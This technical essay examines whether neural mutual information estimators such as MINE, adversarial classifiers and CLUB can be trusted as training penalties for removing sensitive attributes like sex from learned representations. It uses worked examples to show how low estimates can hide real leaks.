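# How far neural mutual information estimators can be trusted as training penalties

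## What the penalty is meant to do

A mutual information penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective that discourages the network from encoding a chosen fact about its input. Networks that turn a photograph, a recording or a medical scan into a list of numbers tend to keep more information than the task requires, which can include things a developer wants kept out, such as a person's sex or a speaker's identity. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Nobody can compute it exactly for data of this kind, so developers train a second network to estimate it and train the first to lower the estimate. A low estimate may not mean that the information is gone.

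In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) trained an age classifier on photographs of actors from the film site IMDb, where the women tend to be younger than the men. The classifier learned that pattern and tended to guess too low for women and too high for men. A second classifier could predict a person's sex from the first one's internal features with 99% accuracy. Alvi and colleagues then trained a version with an added term that pushed a sex classifier's output towards an even split. Afterwards, a sex classifier was right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on age fell from 79% to 74%, in a run that also removed ancestral origin and head pose. The added term doesn't estimate mutual information, but it has the same purpose as a penalty that does. They don't say whether the 56% comes from the classifier used during training or from a new one fitted to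 the finished features.

### Definitions

The *encoder* is the network being trained. It takes an input X, here a photograph of a person's face, and outputs a vector Z, the *representation*, from which a further layer predicts age. The *sensitive attribute* S is the variable that Z should carry no information about, here the person's sex. Withholding S from the encoder's input is not enough, because X may still contain information about it (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*), as a photograph of a face does.

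The mutual information between Z and S compares how often pairs of values occur together with how often they would if the two variables were unrelated:

I(Z;S) = E[ log ( p(Z,S) / (p(Z) p(S)) ) ]

The average E runs over pairs drawn from the joint distribution. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) uses the equivalent form I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), where H(S) is the entropy of S, or the uncertainty about S before Z is known, and H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. A two-valued attribute that splits the data evenly has an entropy of one bit, so if S is sex in a balanced set of faces, I(Z;S) lies between 0 and 0.693 nats.

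Mutual information is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, that is, when the representations of women and of men have the same distribution. No predictor of S from Z can then do better than chance. Zero correlation does not guarantee this. Suppose a feature were +1 or −1, equally often, for men's faces and 0 for women's. Its correlation with sex would be zero, but a predictor could still infer sex from it without error.

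The other attraction of the measure is the data processing inequality. If an attacker computes a guess Ŝ from Z alone, then S → X → Z → Ŝ is a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it, and

I(Ŝ;S) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S)

No computation on Z, however elaborate, adds information about S. One limit on I(Z;S) therefore covers every attacker who works from Z, including those that nobody has built yet, and every decision that someone later bases on Z. (An attacker who also holds the person's name has a second source of information, which the limit does not cover.)

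By the same inequality, a representation that determines age perfectly must carry at least as much information about sex as age does. In the IMDb pictures age is itself a clue to sex, so removing all information about sex would make the representation less precise about age. Developers generally settle for a compromise, keeping some information about sex and losing some precision about age.

### The training loop

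The usual objective expresses that compromise as a sum:

L = L_task + λ · Î(Z;S)

L_task is the ordinary loss, for example the error on age. Î(Z;S) is the estimate of the mutual information, and the weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up to lower it. The *penalty* is the product λÎ(Z;S). Song and colleagues prefer a hard constraint, I(Z;S) < ε, but checking it still requires an estimate or a bound.

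The estimate comes from a *critic*, an auxiliary network that takes in Z and, in some designs, S as well. The main designs are MINE (the estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced), adversarial classifiers that predict S from Z, and CLUB, whose designers intended it as an upper bound. They differ in how they turn the critic's output into a number, and share roughly the same loop. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, give a clear version of it, using MINE:

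1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels for S, and run the inputs through the encoder.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the critic to improve its estimate. Repeat this on new batches a set number of times.
3. Draw another batch, hold the critic fixed, and adjust the encoder to lower the task loss plus λ times the estimate.
4. Go back to the first step.

Ragonesi and colleagues made 80 critic updates for each encoder update when the task was to recognise coloured digits, and 40 when it was to classify IMDb faces. The critic is updated repeatedly because every encoder update changes the distribution of Z, which makes the previous estimate unreliable.

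In the third step, the encoder receives a gradient from the critic. For each photograph, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change in Z would lower the critic's estimate. If Z contains information about the person's sex that doesn't affect the critic's output, that information contributes nothing to the gradient, so the penalty doesn't push the encoder to remove it.

The estimate is often also used to choose λ, because a validation set drawn from the same biased source as the training data is a poor guide to the right value. Ragonesi and colleagues, for example, choose the highest λ at which the model still fits its training data and the estimate still falls. An error in the estimate can therefore affect both the gradients and the choice of model.

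### Four uses of one objective

Developers fill in the two variables in different ways.

In privacy work, such as *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), Z is the output that one language-model agent passes to the next, and S is the confidential context that only the first agent holds. In fairness work, *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) takes Z to be the features of a retinal image in a glaucoma-detection system, and S to be the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. In leakage removal, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) deals with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during its training. Z is the reward model's last hidden states, and S is an irrelevant property of the answers, such as their length. In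 disentanglement, both variables are learned codes. *MuteSwap* (Liu, Fang and Lin, 2025) turns silent video into speech in another person's voice, and penalises the mutual information between a code for the speech content read from the lips and a code for the speaker's identity read from the face.

The first two uses both aim to make the released data independent of the secret. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) notes that this condition is called perfect privacy in one literature and perfect demographic parity in the other. Disentanglement differs because neither variable is a fixed label, so both distributions shift during training and there is no single accuracy figure to check the result against.

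Under the data processing inequality, a limit on mutual information at one stage of a model also applies to anything computed from that stage, but not necessarily to earlier stages. Li and colleagues apply the penalty to the hidden states, which come before the reward model's preference, so a true limit there also applies to the preference. Elhabebe and colleagues take their measurement after the features. They compute mutual information, without a critic, from how closely each image matches 64 learned reference vectors, in batches of 32 images. These matches are a function of the features and can carry less information about race than the features do, so a reading of zero for the matches would not show that the features carry none. Elhabebe and colleagues also apply adversarial classifiers to the features.

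### From nats to attacker accuracy

A mutual information figure in nats is hard to judge on its own. When S takes two equally likely values, the figure can be converted into a limit on how often an attacker can guess S correctly.

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups, and let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of values. The best possible attacker has an accuracy of 1/2 + D/2. The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₀ and P₁ from their even mixture, and each of them lies at a distance of D/2 from that mixture. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the distance. So I ≥ 2(D/2)² = D²/2, which rearranges to D ≤ √(2I), and

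accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(I/2)

The distance D also limits the gap between the two groups in any yes-or-no decision based on Z, such as the difference in their approval rates from a lender. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) states more generally that, for every downstream model, I(Z;S) is at least a certain strictly increasing function of the gap. In the balanced case, the gap is at most √(2I(Z;S)).

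| True I(Z;S) in nats | In bits | Limit on attacker accuracy | Limit on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 72.4% | 44.7 points |
| 0.01 | 0.0144 | 57.1% | 14.1 points |
| 0.001 | 0.00144 | 52.2% | 4.5 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.000144 | 50.7% | 1.4 points |

Small leaks matter because the limit on the attacker's advantage scales with the square root of the information, so cutting the information a hundredfold cuts the limit only tenfold. An attacker can come close to the limit at these sizes, since a representation containing only a guess at sex that is right 57% of the time would carry about 0.0098 nats.

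An attacker's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the information. If the accuracy is a, I(Z;S) is at least 2(a − 1/2)², so the 56% that Alvi and colleagues were left with implies at least about 0.007 nats, assuming the test faces are evenly split by sex. For their original 99%, Fano's inequality gives a tighter bound of at least 0.637 of the possible 0.693 nats. On their own scale, from the original accuracy down to chance, they had removed 88% of the information about sex. In nats, the guaranteed minimum fell by about 99%, yet sex could still be predicted better than chance. A critic that missed 0.01 nats could give an estimate of zero for features like these. The penalty can therefore distinguish 56% accuracy from chance only if its estimate is right to within thousandths of a nat.

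The penalty has to do more in a pipeline of agents. Asif and Amiri prove that if each of three agents leaks at most 0.01 nats about its own secret, and the secrets are independent, the final output can leak at most 0.07 nats about all of them together, or seven times the limit for each agent. That multiplier roughly doubles with each agent added, and any error in the estimates of each agent's leakage grows with it.

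Accuracy is an average, so a low value can hide a serious leak. The same 0.01 nats could come from a representation that reveals S with certainty for 14 people in every thousand and gives no information about the rest. The attacker's overall accuracy would then be only 50.7%. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* uses a point-wise constraint instead of limiting mutual information.

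### Two ways for the estimate to fall

All of these conversions apply to the true mutual information, whereas the encoder trains against the estimate. Call the difference between them the *estimation gap*, so that

Î(Z;S) = I(Z;S) − gap

An encoder update can lower the left-hand side by lowering I(Z;S), which brings the distributions for women and men closer together. It can also lower it by widening the gap, which leaves the information in Z in a form the critic fails to detect.

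In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied a mutual information penalty to the IMDb faces. They are confident that their critic can no longer predict the unwanted attribute by the end of training because the encoder has unlearned it, not because the critic is poorly trained. Their results lend this some support. They trained an age classifier on young women and older men, then tested it on older women and young men, and the penalty raised its accuracy from 54% to 65%. The classifier was therefore relying less on sex, but these accuracy figures do not measure how much information about sex remained in the features.

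Ragonesi and colleagues instead argue that adversarial methods work by "fooling" a classifier, while theirs minimises the information that the estimator measures. That distinction holds only as long as the estimator is accurate, because in both cases the encoder follows the gradient of a critic's output. The estimate can be the same whether the encoder has discarded a person's sex or encoded it in a form the critic cannot detect.

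## Why a low reading from MINE or an adversarial classifier proves little

With unlimited data, MINE and adversarial classifiers cannot overestimate mutual information, but they can greatly underestimate it. This makes them safe for developers who want to raise mutual information, because the true value is at least as high as the estimate. A penalty lowers the estimate instead, and the true value can still be much higher than a low estimate.

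### The bound behind MINE

MINE's critic is a function T(z,s) that assigns a number to each pair of a representation and an attribute value. Let P be the distribution of real pairs, and Q the distribution of pairs whose z and s come from two people picked independently. (Shuffling the values of S within a batch gives samples from Q.) The estimate is

Î = E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp T]

and training adjusts T to make it as large as possible. A high value requires T to be higher on real pairs than on shuffled ones, which is possible only if the two kinds of pair differ.

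This expression is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and no choice of T can lift it above I(Z;S). The proof that Belghazi and colleagues give is short. Use T to reweight Q into a new distribution G:

G(z,s) = Q(z,s) · exp T(z,s) / E_Q[exp T]

The divisor makes the probabilities in G sum to one. Taking the logarithm of G/Q and averaging over real pairs gives E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp T], which is Î. The true mutual information is the average of log(P/Q) over the same pairs, so subtracting one from the other leaves

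I(Z;S) − Î = E_P[log(P/G)] = KL(P‖G)

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so every critic, however badly trained, gives a value at or below the true one. The two values are equal only when G matches P, which requires T to be log(P/Q) plus a constant.

A critic that has learned nothing also satisfies the lower bound. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, give an extreme case in which X is one of 256 equally likely symbols and the system transmits it unaltered. Z then equals X and the leak is 8 bits, but a critic that outputs 0 for every pair gives an estimate of 0. They were reviewing experiments in which a user's device and a remote server each run part of a language model, and one claim treated a near-zero MINE estimate as proof of a small leak. They object that the inequality "points in the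 wrong direction" to support that claim, and count the estimate only as a failure to detect a leak. Adding a second estimator of the same type doesn't help, because it gives only another lower bound.

### The classifier's version

An adversarial classifier takes in z alone and outputs a probability r(s|z) for each value of S. Its training loss is the cross-entropy, E_P[−log r(S|Z)], which is high when the classifier gives the correct answer a low probability. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S|Z), and H(S|Z) has the same form as the cross-entropy, but with the true probabilities p(s|z) where the classifier has its predictions. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the estimate uses the predictions:

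Î = H(S) − E_P[−log r(S|Z)]

Subtracting this from the true value cancels H(S) and leaves

I(Z;S) − Î = E_P[ log ( p(S|Z) / r(S|Z) ) ] = E_Z[ KL( p(s|Z) ‖ r(s|Z) ) ]

The estimation gap is therefore the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's predictions, averaged over representations. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this result to explain why newly trained classifiers could recover private attributes that the classifiers used in training had largely missed.

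Suppose that every face in a balanced set has features that make one sex 57% likely, and the classifier answers 50% for all of them. Its cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as H(S), so the estimate is zero. The true information is 0.0098 nats, so the gap between it and the estimate is also 0.0098. If the classifier instead answered 54% for the more likely sex, the estimate would rise to 0.0080 and the gap would shrink to 0.0018.

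The classifier is a special case of MINE's critic. Setting T = log r(s|z) − log p(s) makes the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan expression zero, and the first term becomes H(S) minus the cross-entropy. Both therefore share any weakness that comes from the bound's direction.

### Raising a lower bound and lowering one

With the estimate split into true information and gap, the encoder's objective is

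L = L_task + λ · I(Z;S) − λ · gap

The minus sign rewards the encoder for widening the gap, while the critic's own updates narrow it again.

Maximising mutual information avoids this problem. Belghazi and colleagues use MINE to make a generative network's output more varied, by maximising the mutual information between the output and part of the network's random input. Training then adjusts both the generator and the critic to raise the estimate. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimate is a lower bound, so an estimate of 2 nats means the true value is at least 2 nats.

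"Mutual Information Neural Estimation" also uses MINE to make a digit classifier's representation discard detail about the image. The classifier's error rate fell to 1.01%, compared with 1.38% for a plain network and 1.13% for an earlier method based on a different bound. This shows that the penalty helped the classifier, but the error rates don't measure how much detail the representation still contained, and MINE's estimate could not have given an upper limit on it.

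*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) calls this a fundamental problem with adversarial approaches to fairness, and points out that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the critic comes from a restricted family. Song and colleagues start from a better quantity, an upper bound on I(Z;S), but they cannot compute it. The adversary they train to approximate it gives a lower bound on that upper bound, which may be above or below the true mutual information.

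### The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training nevertheless has a sound justification in principle. Suppose a developer has unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function, and retrains the critic to its optimum before every encoder update. The best critic closes the gap completely, so

min over encoders of [ L_task + λ · max over critics of Î ] = min over encoders of [ L_task + λ · I(Z;S) ]

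Roy and Boddeti prove in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* that, with the encoder fixed, the optimal classifier predicts exactly p(s|z). The argument about classifiers depends on this result.

Where the estimate equals the true mutual information, the encoder's gradient is correct too. The true value minus the estimate is never negative, so this gap is at its minimum wherever it is zero. If the gap is smooth, its slope with respect to the encoder's weights is zero there, so the estimate and the true mutual information have the same gradient.

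On this view, an adversarial method leaks because its critic was not trained well enough. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive the adversarial loss from H(S) − H(S|Z) in this way and attribute part of its error to critics that miss the optimum. They suggest that training the critic for longer might help, although they prefer a method with no critic. Song and colleagues state a similar condition for their own method, which gives the true upper bound as the adversary approaches global optimality. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* rejects that version of the bound because an underperforming adversary could let an unfair representation pass the test.

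A developer cannot directly check the condition, because the gap depends on p(s|z), and a critic is needed only when p(s|z) is unknown.

### A leak that a linear critic cannot detect

Critics used in practice have a limited size. Belghazi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, some neural network can bring MINE's bound within that tolerance of the true value. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be for a particular Z, and Z keeps changing as the encoder trains.

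Let S and A be independent fair bits, and let the representation be Z = (A, A xor S), where A xor S is 1 if A and S differ and 0 if they match. The two components of Z are equal when S is 0 and different when S is 1. Comparing them always recovers S, so I(Z;S) is 1 bit, the most it can be. But each component on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of S.

If the critic is logistic regression, its estimate is zero. Logistic regression converts m, a weighted sum of the two components and a constant, into a probability. If y is +1 when S is 1 and −1 when S is 0, the cross-entropy is the average of log(1 + exp(−y·m)). Neither component is correlated with y, so the average of y·m is zero. Because log(1 + exp(−x)) is convex, its average is at least its value at the average of x, which here is log 2, or 1 bit, the whole of H(S). The critic reaches this minimum by setting every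 weight to zero and predicting 50% each time. A MINE critic T that is linear in z for each value of S also gives an estimate of zero. Such a T has the same average over real pairs as over shuffled ones, so the Donsker–Varadhan expression is at most zero.

Extra training would not help, because the highest estimate this critic can reach is already zero. A small hidden layer would be enough to detect the leak, but the construction extends to larger critics. Suppose the representation contains k random bits and one more bit that is the xor of all of them and S. The k + 1 bits together determine S, but any k of them are independent of it, so a critic that ignores even one bit cannot detect the leak.

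For an encoder trained against the linear critic, the options compare as follows.

| Representation | True information | Best linear estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, S) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (A, A xor S) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the first row to either of the others removes the whole penalty. If S helps with the task, the objective favours the xor version, because dropping S raises the task loss, while the xor version keeps S available to any task layer that can compare two bits. How often gradient descent finds such an encoding is an empirical question.

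### Too few steps and too little data

A critic large enough to detect a leak can also miss it if training stops too early. Suppose one component of Z is +0.001 for men and −0.001 for women. Logistic regression can separate the two perfectly with a large enough weight. But after 80 steps of plain gradient descent from a weight of zero, at a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is only 0.004 and the estimate is about 0.000002 nats out of a possible 0.693. With the component first rescaled to ±1, the same 80 steps give about 0.56 nats.

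Gupta and colleagues found something similar in trained models. They tested representations from several published methods on two standard fairness datasets, one of census records and one of patients' health records. For some adversarial methods, a classifier trained directly on Z could not predict the sensitive attribute. After standard scaling, which shifts and stretches each component to zero mean and unit variance, prediction became very easy, even for a model no more complex than the original adversary. Scaling adds no information, and a network's first layer can perform it, so the critic's size is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. They note that most such methods take one or a few gradient steps instead of maximising exactly.

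The proofs above also use averages over the whole distribution, but a real critic has only a finite sample, so its estimate can err in either direction. A theorem by Belghazi and colleagues gives a sample size that is sufficient to estimate MINE's bound to a chosen accuracy. For a critic with 10,000 weights and outputs between −1 and 1, and with the theorem's other two constants set to 1, that size is about 2.8 billion samples for an accuracy of 0.01 nats at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer samples are usually enough in practice, but the theorem offers no assurance at the dataset sizes developers have.

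### Gradient reversal

A popular shortcut trains the critic and encoder in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it for classifiers that must work on a new kind of data, where S is the domain each example comes from. The method places a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the critic. On the forward pass, the layer leaves Z unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the same calculation trains the critic to predict S better and the encoder to make that prediction worse.

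In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), every part of the model takes one gradient step per batch, so the critic gets one update per encoder update. Ragonesi and colleagues gave their critic 40 or 80. As written, the 2015 paper's update rule also multiplies the critic's step by λ, the penalty's weight, so choosing a small weight slows the critic's training.

The simplest form of the method uses logistic regression as its critic, which misses the xor leak. That may be good enough for the method's original purpose. The theorem behind it bounds a classifier's error on the new data using a divergence that a chosen family of classifiers can detect, and requires the critic's family to include the label predictor's. If only the label predictor will use the features, a leak that neither it nor the critic can detect does little harm. Privacy is a harder case because the attacker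 chooses which classifier to use on the features.

### Pushing the critic towards uncertainty

An encoder trained to maximise the critic's cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by pushing the cross-entropy above chance level. If a fixed critic assigns 90% probability to the wrong sex for every face, its cross-entropy is 2.30 nats and the mutual information estimate is −1.61. The encoder's loss is then lower than it would be for features with no information at all, even though reversing the critic's answers would give the correct sex for every face.

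Roy and Boddeti change the encoder's objective. The critic still learns to predict S, but the encoder now pushes the critic's output towards a uniform distribution, which has maximum entropy. The encoder is therefore no longer rewarded for making the critic confidently wrong. It also needs no labels for S, since it uses only the critic's output. They compare the two games in a small linear model with one weight each for encoder, critic and task predictor. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the original game circles its equilibrium without converging, while the maximum-entropy game converges to it. In a second test, with points drawn from four Gaussian clusters, a new classifier trained on the finished representation identified the sensitive attribute 63% of the time after maximum-entropy training and 70% after the original training.

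With an ideal critic, each of the two losses would equal −H(S|Z) plus a constant, so minimising either would minimise I(Z;S). The maximum-entropy loss matters only because critics are imperfect, and it fixes one consequence of that. A critic can still miss information that Z contains. In the xor example, the best linear critic already outputs 50% for every input, so the maximum-entropy loss is at its minimum even though Z reveals S completely. Roy and Boddeti's method is also among those whose representations leaked after standard scaling in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

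### An accurate value with the wrong gradient

Even when the estimate is close to the true mutual information, it can still move the encoder in the wrong direction. Training updates the encoder using the gradient of the estimate, which is the gradient of the true information minus the gradient of the gap between the two, and a small gap can have a large gradient. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1,000,000z) to a function of z changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1,000.

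Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue against the usual estimators in *Mutual Information Gradient Estimation for Representation Learning*, observing that for any finite set of samples, infinitely many functions match the true mutual information at those samples but have arbitrarily different gradients. Smoothness only partly limits this error in the gradient. If the gap between the estimate and the true value grows as the square of some weight in the encoder, shrinking the gap a hundredfold makes its slope only ten times smaller. The true mutual information is also smooth and has a minimum of zero, so its gradient shrinks in the same way near that minimum. Late in training, when little information remains, the erroneous part of the gradient can be as large as the correct part.

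One test of MINE uses two vectors of d Gaussian variables with correlation ρ between matching components, so the true mutual information is known, and its derivative with respect to ρ is dρ/(1 − ρ²). With 5 components, MINE's estimates of the value and the gradient were reasonable but not smooth. With 10 and 20 components, and with stronger correlation, MINE underestimated the true value and its gradient became heavily biased. A penalty on a two-valued attribute deals with much smaller quantities. At d = 20 and ρ = 0.9 the true value is 16.6 nats, while the maximum for sex in a balanced set of faces is 0.693. The experiment confirms that an estimator's gradient can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure the error at the low values a penalty is meant to reach by the end of training.

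Their alternative, MIGE, estimates the gradient directly. It uses samples and a kernel method to approximate the *score* of a distribution, which is the gradient of its log density. In the Gaussian test, its gradients were smoother and more accurate than MINE's. *Information Gradient for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) extends the idea to networks of many connected variables, with a formula that gives the exact gradient from a difference of scores. When the scores have no closed form, the method has to learn them from data, and any errors carry over into the gradient. MIGE also doesn't output a value for the mutual information, so a developer who trains with it needs another way to measure how much information about S is left.

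## When CLUB is an upper bound and when it is not

An upper bound suits a penalty better than a lower bound because the true mutual information cannot exceed it. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2020) proposed the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound for this purpose. It is an upper bound when computed with the exact distribution of Z within each group, but developers almost never know that distribution, so they train a network to approximate it. The resulting estimate, vCLUB, can fall below the true mutual information, and can even be zero when Z reveals S completely.

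### CLUB with the true distribution

For the face classifier, CLUB needs p(z|s), the distribution of representations among women and among men. With P again the distribution of real pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs, the definition is

CLUB = E_P[log p(Z|S)] − E_Q[log p(Z|S)]

The first term is the average log-probability of a person's representation given their own sex. The second is the same average, but given the sex of someone picked at random. The more the two groups' representations differ, the further the second term falls below the first.

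The proof that CLUB is an upper bound takes a few lines. The mutual information equals E_P[log p(Z|S)] − E[log p(Z)], so subtracting it from CLUB cancels the first term of each and leaves

CLUB − I(Z;S) = E_Z[ log p(Z) − E_S[log p(Z|S)] ]

where the inner average runs over S independently of Z. Now p(z) is itself the average of p(z|s) over S. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the bracket is never negative. It is zero everywhere only if p(z|s) is the same for every s, which means that Z and S are independent.

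The mutual information is KL(P‖Q), and CLUB exceeds it by KL(Q‖P), which can be much larger. Suppose S is a fair bit and Z is a copy of it that is sometimes flipped.

| Chance of a flip | True information in nats | CLUB in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.0098 | 0.0197 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.879 |
| 1% | 0.637 | 2.25 |
| 0% | 0.693 | infinite |

At a 10% flip rate, CLUB already exceeds 0.693 nats, the maximum possible mutual information with a fair bit. For weak leaks, CLUB is only about twice the true value, so the looseness of the bound matters least near the end of training, when little information remains.

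*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes a tighter upper bound, the leave-one-out bound, which compares the probability of each z given its own s with its average probability given the s of every other example in the batch. It takes the logarithm after averaging, whereas CLUB averages the logarithms, so by Jensen's inequality it is never higher than CLUB. For the 10% flip and a batch of 64, it gives about 0.373 nats. Cheng and colleagues found that a version with a learned distribution was numerically unstable in training, and on one task the loss did not decrease.

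### What the learned version loses

An encoder that adds known noise to its output has a known distribution for each photograph, which supports real bounds of a different kind. But p(z|s) averages over all photographs of women, or of men, and nobody can write that down. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a network q(z|s) to approximate it. (The lower-case q is this learned model and has no connection with Q, the shuffled pairs.) The result is the variational form:

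vCLUB = E_P[log q(Z|S)] − E_Q[log q(Z|S)]

The proof above no longer works, because the average of q(z|s) over S need not equal p(z). To see what replaces it, let M(z,s) = q(z|s)p(s) be the joint distribution that the model implies. Subtracting the mutual information and regrouping the terms gives

vCLUB − I(Z;S) = E_Q[ log ( p(Z) / q(Z|S) ) ] − E_P[ log ( p(Z|S) / q(Z|S) ) ] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M)

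Both divergences are nonnegative, but their difference can be negative. vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when the model's distribution is at least as close to the distribution of real pairs as to that of shuffled pairs.

Two results in "CLUB" follow from this identity. Theorem 3.2 is that if KL(P‖M) ≤ KL(Q‖M), then I(Z;S) ≤ vCLUB, with equality when Z and S are independent. Corollary 3.3 covers the opposite case. If the divergence of q(z|s) from the true p(z|s), averaged over S, is at most ε, and M is closer to the shuffled pairs, then vCLUB differs from the true value by less than ε. In both cases

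I(Z;S) ≤ vCLUB + ε

Cheng and colleagues write that vCLUB "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. They add that it can equal the mutual information even when Z and S are dependent. A vCLUB estimate of zero does not show that Z and S are independent. If q ignores s, log q depends only on z, which has the same distribution in real and shuffled pairs, so the averages of log q over the two sets of pairs cancel whatever Z contains.

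Later papers do not always keep the condition. *LEGO* (2025), on removing users' attributes from recommender systems, repeats both the warning and the theorem. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026), on images of skin lesions, states the inequality for a learned q without the condition, and Li and colleagues assert it for any q. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) uses a related bound that holds for the optimal critic, but then substitutes a learned critic.

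### A complete leak with a low reading

Suppose Z is a single number that is −1 or +1, equally often, for women (S = 0) and −2 or +2 for men (S = 1). The absolute value of Z gives the person's sex without error, so in a balanced dataset the true mutual information between Z and S is 0.693 nats.

Suppose q(z|s) is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each sex, which is a common choice. The best fit has a mean of 0 for both sexes and a variance of 1 for women and 4 for men. The Gaussians' normalising constants cancel in vCLUB, leaving only the terms z²/(2 × variance). On real pairs, these terms average 0.5 for each sex. On shuffled pairs, z² averages 2.5, so the terms average 1.25 under the women's Gaussian and 0.3125 under the men's, or 0.781 overall. The vCLUB estimate is therefore 0.781 − 0.5 = 0.281 nats, about 40% of the true value.

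If the two Gaussians must share one variance, the best fit is the same Gaussian for both sexes, with variance 2.5. The CLUB estimate is then exactly zero.

These figures don't depend on Z taking only four values. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 turns the points into narrow peaks, but the true mutual information is still 0.693 nats to three decimal places, and the two readings are 0.280 and 0. CLUB with the true distribution would be about 100 nats, because shuffled pairs that fall where the true density is tiny add a lot to it. On the same data, CLUB can therefore be far above the true value while vCLUB is far below it.

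A larger network would not help here, because its input is a single bit and it can output only two means and two variances. An encoder could also bring the estimate from the more flexible Gaussian down to zero by placing men at 0 half the time and at ±√2 otherwise. Both sexes would then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but Z would still reveal sex completely.

### Which variable to predict

Mutual information is symmetric, so a developer can learn q(s|z) instead. This makes q a classifier of the kind that adversarial methods use, and the two estimates are closely related. Writing Î for the adversarial estimate from the same classifier,

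vCLUB = Î + E_Z[ KL( p(s) ‖ q(s|Z) ) ]

The added term measures how much the classifier's predictions differ from the base rates. It is never negative, so vCLUB is always at least as large as the adversarial estimate.

For the faces whose features make one sex 57% likely, the true information is 0.0098 nats. A classifier that answers 54% gives an adversarial estimate of 0.0080, which is too low, but a vCLUB of 0.0112, which is a valid upper bound. If it answers 52%, vCLUB is 0.0056 and the bound fails. The crossover is at about 53.5%, so the classifier needs to find only half of the 7-point advantage that the features offer. This tolerance is an improvement on adversarial training. But if the classifier misses a leak altogether and always answers 50%, both estimates are zero. Logistic regression does this on the xor representation and on the ±1 and ±2 example, where the two sexes have the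 same mean.

In disentanglement both variables are vectors, and neither is the obvious one for q to predict. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that using only one direction can go wrong. If q predicts code B from code A, the encoder can lower vCLUB by bunching all the A codes together and spreading the B codes apart, which moves information out of A. The paper illustrates this with a linear q but doesn't prove that it happens in trained models. In the limit, A would be constant and share no information with B, so the low estimate would be correct, but A would be useless as a code.

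Their remedy is to average vCLUB over both directions. Recommendations became more accurate and more consistent on two datasets, but these improvements don't measure how much information the codes still share. They call it obvious that the average is "still an upper bound", but the estimate in each direction can be too low, so the average can be too.

They also fit q by squared error, which amounts to using a Gaussian with fixed variance. With any such q, vCLUB also depends on the scale of the representations if it is computed with the same fixed variance. Suppose the variance is 1 and the average representations of the two sexes are at +a and −a. With q fitted perfectly to those averages, vCLUB is a². Multiplying every representation by 0.1 makes vCLUB 100 times smaller but removes no information.

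### Can a developer check the fit?

Cheng and colleagues make their case for vCLUB on the quality of q. Training q to give the observed representations a high likelihood is the same as minimising KL(P‖M), because

KL(P‖M) = E_P[log p(Z|S)] − E_P[log q(Z|S)]

and only the last term depends on q. They argue that a network with enough capacity can make this divergence very small. By the corollary, vCLUB is then either an upper bound or wrong by a very small amount.

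The reasoning is sound if q fits the true conditional distribution well. Their analysis of how good the fit can be covers the case where the true conditional is a Gaussian with unit variance and q has the same form. Training with the penalty does not push the encoder to keep Z in that form, and the ±1 and ±2 example does not have it.

Checking Theorem 3.2's condition directly is circular. The difference between the two divergences it compares is vCLUB − I(Z;S), so verifying the condition is the same as verifying that vCLUB is an upper bound on I(Z;S).

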